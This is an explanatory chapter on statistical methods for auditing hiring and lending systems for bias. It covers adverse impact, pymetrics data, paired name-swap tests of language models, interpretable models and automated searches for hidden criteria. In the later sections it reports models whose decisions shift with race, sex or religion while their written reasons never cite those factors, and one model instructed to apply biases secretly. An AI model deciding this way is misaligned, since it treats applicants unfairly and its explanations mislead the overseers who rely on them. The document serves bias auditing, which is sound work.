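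where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and s the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

A finding of adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with job performance. If the company had shown that the diploma was necessary, the requirement would have been legal despite its effect on Black employees.

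The result also depends on which decisions the tester pools. Suppose a vendor's software screens 500 Black and 500 white applicants for a warehouse job and the same numbers for a finance job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70% | 60% | (most selected group) |
| Finance job | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
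| Both together | 52.5% | 55% | 0.95 |

The finance job shows clear adverse impact, which disappears when the two jobs are combined. Pooling can also create a false alarm. Suppose a system recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 40% for another, with the same rates for Black and white applicants. If Black applicants send three quarters of their applications to the second job and white applicants send three quarters to the first, the pooled rates are 50% and 70%. The ratio is then 0.71, even though the system recommends both groups at the same rate within each job.

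### Hiring recommendations from pymetrics

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the first of these effects in real decisions. They obtained data from pymetrics, whose software recommends job applicants to employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

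Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Positions receive an average of 2,404 applications, so employers are unlikely to consider anyone the model does not recommend.

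The company pymetrics had taken more precautions than most. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company tried to prevent adverse impact. Its models did not receive applicants' race or sex. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group" of past players who had stated their race and sex. This group typically had more than 10,000 people, with equal proportions from each race and sex. The company searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias, and released no model with an impact ratio below 0.8.

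Wilson and colleagues audited this process in 2020, and the company passed. The company paid for the audit through a grant to their university, and gave them its source code and the records of seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They then supplied manipulated employee data, as a dishonest client might, and could not get a biased model past the checks. The company's own researchers also analyzed combined results from real applicants and found no gap between groups that would prompt scrutiny.

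When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they got a similar result. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above the limit.

They then examined each position separately, as in American guidelines for employers, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The results below are corrected for the number of tests.

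| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The share of applications is higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions drew many applicants. If the screening had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more Black applications and 29,320 more Asian applications would have passed. Grouping positions by type of occupation hid the problem in every type except architecture and engineering.

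Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to an affected position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives this figure as 26%, which is actually the share of applications. The two shares differ because some people applied to several positions.

The new findings are consistent with the audit, which checked whether the company's tests worked as described. Wilson and colleagues had warned that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job, and they relied on the company's promise to retest models on real applicants. The audit did not cover that retesting. The cutoffs also differed. The company tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while Bommasani and colleagues used a score of 0.5.

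The choice of cutoff can considerably change the ratio between two groups' selection rates. If the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, a cutoff that selects 50% of the higher-scoring group selects 40% of the lower, a ratio of 0.80. A cutoff that selects 10% of the higher-scoring group selects 6.3% of the lower, a ratio of 0.63. Some of the company's clients divided applicants into three or five tiers, so their ratios in practice may have differed from those in the study.

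Missing data is a more serious limitation. Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the total effect, because they could not count the remaining applicants and had to leave out many positions. But the estimate for any single position could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who don't.

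The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done in the job. Without one, they could compare selection rates but not error rates, and could not tell whether the employers had a valid reason for the gaps or could have used a fairer model. They also did not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations.

The study also found that, among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce, a pattern that comparing groups would not reveal. In data from an earlier experiment with 108 large American firms, which did not share a single screening system, such repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if decisions were independent. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of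 its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But a person applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

### How many people a comparison needs

Examining each position separately makes the samples smaller, and small samples can easily hide a real gap. Suppose a rule selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. A tester wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. With equal groups, the z-test requires

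n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.5 − 0.4)²

people in each group, or about 390. The 0.45 is the average of the two selection rates, and the 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number, because the gap is squared.

With only 30 people in each group, a test has about a 12% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. Even if the rule selected 15 of 30 people in one group and 8 of 30 in the other, a ratio of 0.53, z would be 1.86, which is not significant at the 5% level. An employer could then report that it had found no adverse impact, although the test had little chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Reporting the range of gaps that fit the data is more informative. With 100 people in each group and observed rates of 50% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4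 points in favour of the second group to 24 points in favour of the first.

Adding people to the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited white applicants, a tester would need about 190 Black applicants to have the same 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing error rates takes larger samples because each rate is calculated from only some of the cases. If a tenth of patients are seriously ill, detecting a difference between miss rates of 50% and 40% takes about 390 ill patients in each group, or about 3,900 patients in each group overall.

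Testing combinations of groups divides the data further. A rule could select 60% of both white men and Black women but 40% of both white women and Black men. If the four groups were equal in size, men and women would have the same selection rate, as would Black and white people, and the gap would appear only when sex and race were combined. But a tester who combines two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands has 40 groups, and needs about 15,600 people to have 390 in each.

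The audit of pymetrics left out combinations of race and sex because the regulator did not treat them as protected categories. Bommasani and colleagues included them and found that 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. When the groups are smaller and more numerous, that highest rate is more likely to be high by chance.

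### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If a system treated two groups identically in 1,000 positions, about 50 would show a significant gap at the 5% level. The four-fifths rule would remove some of these, mostly in positions with many applicants. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps.

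Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
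3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that test and every test before it.

For example, five positions might have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.20. Without a correction, the first four are significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three remain significant. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01 for every test, so only the first remains significant.

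In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. The evidence of a widespread problem is therefore much stronger for Black applicants. The uncorrected results are still useful because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a regulator may investigate any employer whose position shows adverse impact. A tester can treat the 54 positions that the correction removed for Black applicants as leads and recheck them with new applicants.

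## Changing one detail at a time

A gap between two groups' selection rates can come from the system or from real differences between the applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 also counted. These estimates were imprecise, and even a clear gap could have come from one group having more teaching experience.

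A paired test avoids this problem by submitting two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the decisions. Qualifications can't explain a difference, because they are the same in both versions.

### From fictitious applicants to language models

Social scientists have run such tests on people for at least fifty years, calling them correspondence experiments. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of the best known. In the first, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives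 its gap as 1.6 points after adjusting for the employer and the occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2.1 points.

A recruiter would notice two identical applications under different names, so researchers who test people usually have to vary other details too. A language model can judge each version in a separate conversation with no record of the other, so the two can be identical except for the name. The test has five steps.

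1. Choose the detail to change and the decision to compare.
2. Write two versions of each case, and check that both are believable.
3. Submit some cases twice without changing anything, to measure random variation.
4. Count the pairs that received different decisions, separately for each direction.
5. Test whether the imbalance between the two directions is larger than chance would produce.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

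Gao and colleagues applied this method to fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

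The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these results.

| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the candidate with the white name | 953 |
| Yes only to the candidate with the Black name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To test it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If names had no systematic effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

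(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A fair coin tossed 1,396 times would give 698 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 19, so 953 is almost 14 standard deviations above that average.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the model had said yes to half of all candidates, a comparison of unrelated white and Black candidates would have needed about nine times as many people to measure the gap as precisely. However, the four pairs written for one advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation by resampling whole advertisements. This put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

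Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the twelve later models tested on sex, ten favoured women. The table shows the results for six models, in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap (positive favours white names) | Sex gap (positive favours men) |
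|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which shapes how a model responds to people, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. The audit did not test this explanation, and it included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that other models of that time favoured white names. But it does show that an old audit can be wrong about which group newer models favour. An employer that had found the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo and added points to Black candidates' scores to correct it would have widened the gap in most of the newer models.

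Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes another audit, in which three models that match résumés to job descriptions favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Matching résumés is a different task from answering yes or no, so the results are weak evidence about a chatbot that an employer uses today. Someone needs to run the test again whenever an employer or its software vendor changes the model.

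### Why a tester submits the same case twice

Many systems give different answers to the same input. *Humanless Resources?* describes how the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. The group created ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates. It had each candidate apply to one listing, then had all ten apply to a single listing. On both platforms, identical CVs received different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

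Someone who submitted one résumé to such a platform under two names, and got an interview under only one, could easily mistake this variation for discrimination. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 résumés twice, unchanged, and 60 get different decisions. The tester then changes the name on the second copy. If 60 pairs again differ, 33 in favour of one name and 27 the other, McNemar's statistic is 0.4 and there is no evidence that the name matters. If 90 pairs differ, split 60 to 30, the statistic is 9.3, which is significant.

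Gao and colleagues removed most of this variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero, though employers may use other settings. Even at zero, a trivial edit can change the decision in a borderline case, so a tester can also swap two names from the same group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the number of changes is not evidence of racial bias, but it would still be evidence if the changes in the Emily and Lakisha test mostly favored one of the two names.

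When a model compares two résumés side by side, their order can also affect which one it picks. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that this effect was significant. A model that always picks the first résumé would appear to favour whichever name the tester put there. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) controlled for this by showing each pair of résumés to 22 models twice, swapping the names the second time.

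### Simple tests that missed a bias

A system can pass a paired test and still be biased in use if the test omits details the system normally receives. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using résumés for information technology jobs. They changed candidates' names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked language models whom to interview. They also tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring.

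The instructions against bias seemed to work in a simple test that included little besides them and the résumé. Four models whose internal workings are open to researchers had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all their tests, adding realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

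The effect of each addition was hard to predict. Given details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top 10% test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

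Meta's description of its culture mentioned the value of people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias. But gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted all such phrases.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. A reviewer reading any one of these explanations would have seen only ordinary reasons for hiring or rejecting someone.

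Removing names would not be enough either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Repairing the model from the inside

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex that the models were using. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each piece of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers ran the models on invented decisions about people of different races and sexes, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u along which the model distinguishes them. They then changed every vector v to

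v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so that b is 2. A résumé at 2.8 and another at 1.3 would both move to 2, and the rest of the information in their vectors would stay the same. The researchers did this at every layer, for both race and sex. Setting the position to zero instead was a simpler option, but it damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

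The repair reduced the gaps in the four open models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions without using any information about colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, not just judging its prestige.

The side effects varied between models. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, while the scores of two versions of Gemma-3 fell by 1.1 and 3.7. In situations where the models had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

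The method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet generally can't apply it. The tests also lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. The results are still a strong reason to test a system with the same instructions and background information it will have in use.

### An average that hid opposite gaps

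In November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Automating inequality?*, a study of what happens when AI both writes and screens résumés. The researchers, from Bocconi University in Milan, had registered their plan two years earlier. The registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), describes three conditions in which the model is given information that the job seeker is a woman, given information that the job seeker is a man, or given no information about gender.

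Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that a team used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The models then scored the candidates and recommended salaries.

Overall, men and women received almost the same scores. But women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same proportion in occupations where more than 80% are women. In a simulated first round of screening, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in the most male-dominated occupations.

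Pooling occupations can therefore hide gaps in a paired test, just as pooling jobs can hide adverse impact. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs for jobs done mostly by men, and 60 favour the man and 20 the woman. In another 1,000 pairs, for jobs done mostly by women, 20 favour the man and 60 the woman. McNemar's statistic is 19 for each set, a highly significant result, but the combined counts are 80 and 80, so the pooled test shows no gap. The 160 differing pairs could still be a warning if, for instance, replacing one man's name with another's changed far fewer decisions.

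Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with over 14,000 artificial CVs based on the Mexican labour market. Changing the name and stated sex on a CV from a woman's to a man's raised its score for jobs such as truck driving, while the opposite change raised scores for nursing and primary school teaching. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues that auditors should therefore test each occupation separately.

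The Bocconi team also tested the writing of résumés separately from their assessment. According to Antipov, the models more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a program could still identify the subject's sex from the wording in 81% of cases. Changing only the stated sex on a finished résumé could also change its score. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both by how a model describes her experience and by how it scores that description.

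Asking the models to be neutral made little difference, much as Karvonen and Marks had found. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España. Detailed information about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring them.

These effects are small, but a gap of a few percent can matter when a system screens thousands of people and rejects everyone below a cutoff. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the experiments did not follow real hiring decisions. They also covered only English and the American labour market.

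Averages can also hide gaps. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The result can also depend on which decision is tested. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her. A tester should therefore check every output that the employer will use.

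### Objections and replies

A common objection is that a name conveys more than race or sex. As Keita and colleagues note, it also carries information about education, income and citizenship, and it can suggest a person's age because first names go in and out of fashion. A model that prefers Emily to Lakisha might therefore be responding to social class. This matters more to someone who wants to explain or repair the gap than to the employer, since a name is not a qualification for any job and should not affect the decision, whatever it conveys.

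One remedy is to use many names, so that the result doesn't depend on the associations of a few. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each of their twelve groups. Another remedy is to state the attribute directly, although this can change the result. When the Bocconi team used names instead of stating the applicant's sex, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them.

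Testers can also ask the model to identify an applicant's group. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with "white" applicants in that study are therefore largely comparisons with applicants of no clear race.

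When a test changes several details at once, it is harder to tell which one caused a difference in the results. Keita and colleagues wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions differed in their descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, as well as in name, title and pronouns. The researchers then varied the descriptions separately from the other details on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

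Critics can also object that nobody hires people by asking a chatbot for one word. Gao and colleagues did this, and switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it. Karvonen and Marks's results show that the form of the answer can make a bias appear or disappear, so the objection is a good reason to distrust any single test, but it applies to the test's setup rather than the method itself. Gaebler and colleagues gave models whole applications, including interview transcripts, and asked for a written summary before the rating. The models still rated women and most minority applicants moderately higher, and in further tests on GPT-3.5 this pattern persisted through several changes to the prompt. Roy and colleagues, who compared six forms of answer on 210 résumés, found little or no bias linked to names. They also found numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better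 than pass-or-fail decisions did.

Edited cases can be implausible. If a tester changes a patient's sex but leaves a pregnancy in the record, the system may be reacting to the contradiction. Gaebler and colleagues therefore removed references to husbands, wives and parenthood, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable universities in Texas. Roy and colleagues had fifteen experts review their job descriptions and résumés. Such checks matter more now that programs can generate pairs automatically. But some attributes are hard to change alone. A 60-year-old's career can't plausibly belong to a 25-year-old, so a test of age has to change much of the work history too.

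The most serious limitation is that a paired test can't reveal a bad label. The health-risk software that predicted cost did not use race, so it would have passed a test that changed only a patient's recorded race. A hiring system that deletes names before reading a résumé will pass any test that changes only names, even if it penalises other details linked to race or sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar clues, the gaps in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer applicants' race and sex.

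A partial remedy is to add pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made a second version by removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with errors. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs, but many models fell short of 95%. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even though they could decline to choose.

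A model that picked candidates at random would show no bias in an ordinary paired test, but it would fail this one. However, Castleman and colleagues took the qualifications from job advertisements. If an advertisement requires a degree that has little to do with the work, a model can choose the "better" candidate every time and still not choose the person who would do the job best.

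## Searching for criteria nobody thought to test

Group comparisons and paired tests examine only the attributes someone has listed. A lender that tests for race, sex and age won't discover that its model prefers applications written in formal English. To look for criteria that aren't on the list, a tester can use a model simple enough to read, have a program propose and test candidate criteria, or use tools that show which parts of an input or a network affect the output.

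### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input one weight, scored 0.77. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still decided not to use the networks on patients.

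A less accurate program in the same study produced written rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious risk for pneumonia patients. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the researchers raised the rule at their next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without that care, but the label recorded who died after receiving it, so a model that followed the rule could have sent asthmatic patients home.

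Testing on held-out records could not expose the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. A paired test that added asthma to a patient's record would have exposed it, but only if someone had already suspected that the model handled asthma wrongly.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and they knew several ways to remove this pattern. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, and a network might then rate them as low risk. The researchers chose a logistic regression model instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but in a single visible weight that they could change.

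### Reading a model graph by graph

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to some of the same data with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs.

Training can give each f almost any shape. Each term depends on only one input or one pair of inputs, so a person can inspect it as a graph. For a patient whose risk is otherwise 10%, a contribution of +1 raises it to 23%.

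The model used 46 inputs and had 56 terms. On 4,352 patients held back from training, it scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model came close to matching them.

The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get care sooner and get more of it. The heart-rate graph had no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because staff had entered zero for rates they considered normal or had not measured. Risk was also lower for patients without a particular blood test, probably because doctors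 seldom ordered it for people who looked well.

Whether a pattern is a fault depends on the decision the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The same model needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

Readable models also have limits. A doctor will question a graph in which asthma protects people, but may accept a misleading graph that looks plausible. The graphs show correlations, so a graph can change when developers add or remove another input and retrain. Large models also take too long to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for predicting hospital readmissions, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at one minute per graph. They instead showed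 the six largest contributions for each of three patients. The approach also requires inputs that are meaningful individually, unlike the pixels of an X-ray.

### Having a program propose the criteria

Language models are too large to read in this way, but a program can search for their decision criteria without looking inside them. Arcuschin and colleagues built one to find unstated criteria, which are factors that change a model's decision but do not appear in its stated reasons. The search has five steps.

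1. Sort the cases into ten groups by meaning and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases and suggests concepts that might affect a decision, such as the tone of the writing. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of each case, one with the concept and one without. Another model looks for accidental changes. This check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.
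3. Drop any concept that the tested model already gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. Run a paired test on about 200 cases, then double the number at each stage. Stop early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if a significant result has become very unlikely.
5. Where the two versions received different decisions, read the reasons for both. Drop the concept if more than 30% of them cite it.

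To limit false alarms, the program applies the Bonferroni correction and requires much stronger evidence at the early stages. With 100 concepts, the p-value threshold is about 3 in a trillion after a quarter of the cases and 0.0005 at the final stage.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven language models and three tasks: 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives examples of what the search found.

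| Model and task | Change to the application | Rise in approvals (points) | Share of reasons citing it when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity instead of majority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal language instead of casual | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | Woman instead of man | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish added | 4.0 | 11.8% |
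| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion instead of majority | 3.7 | 12.4% |

Typical effects were 3 to 5 points. The effects of sex and race favoured women and minorities, which agrees with what Karvonen and Marks had found by choosing the attributes themselves. The effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing were new. A follow-up test suggested that the preference for Spanish was partly ethnic or cultural, not just a preference for multilingual people.

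The search reported 52 effects, all of which were significant in a paired test after correction. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. GPT-4.1, for instance, approved women's loans 1.7 percentage points more often, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. The intervals are wider than they need to be because they treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples, so the paired test is the better guide to whether an effect exists. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because a search that stops as soon as a result is significant tends to overestimate them. The effects also overlap, since six of the concepts in the hiring task were different ways of changing an applicant's sex.

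To check the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret ones and correctly left out all the open ones. When they repeated the loan test on another model with five random seeds, bias by sex appeared in all five runs and a preference for proficient English appeared in four.

The main weakness is the list of concepts, which a language model now generates instead of a person. The model is given only 30 cases. If 2% of applications contain a relevant detail, there is a 55% chance that 30 random applications contain none (0.98³⁰), and the model may then leave that detail off the list. Testers can add their own concepts.

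A model can also be biased even when the search finds few unstated criteria. It found none for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, largely because that model often mentions applicants' backgrounds. Grok cited one concept related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the biases still exist. A tester who wants to find every criterion, stated or not, should leave out the filters in steps 3 and 5.

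### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A model's stated reasons may omit something that affected its decision, so asking for them can't replace testing, although it would be much quicker. In the example on religion, Arcuschin and colleagues varied a single sentence about an applicant's faith. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the loan in one version, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. In the other, it approved the loan, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either version.

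In another application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, citing possible fraud and an income inconsistent with his job. When the text described him as African American, it approved the loan, citing the same income as a strength. As in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, neither explanation would look suspicious on its own.

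Conversely, a model can mention a factor without relying on it. Grok, for example, wrote that one applicant's heritage was irrelevant to the loan. Training a model to reason at length also does not necessarily make its stated reasons more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated criteria for loan decisions in QwQ-32B, which had such training, as in a related model without it.

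### Patterns in the data and patterns a model uses

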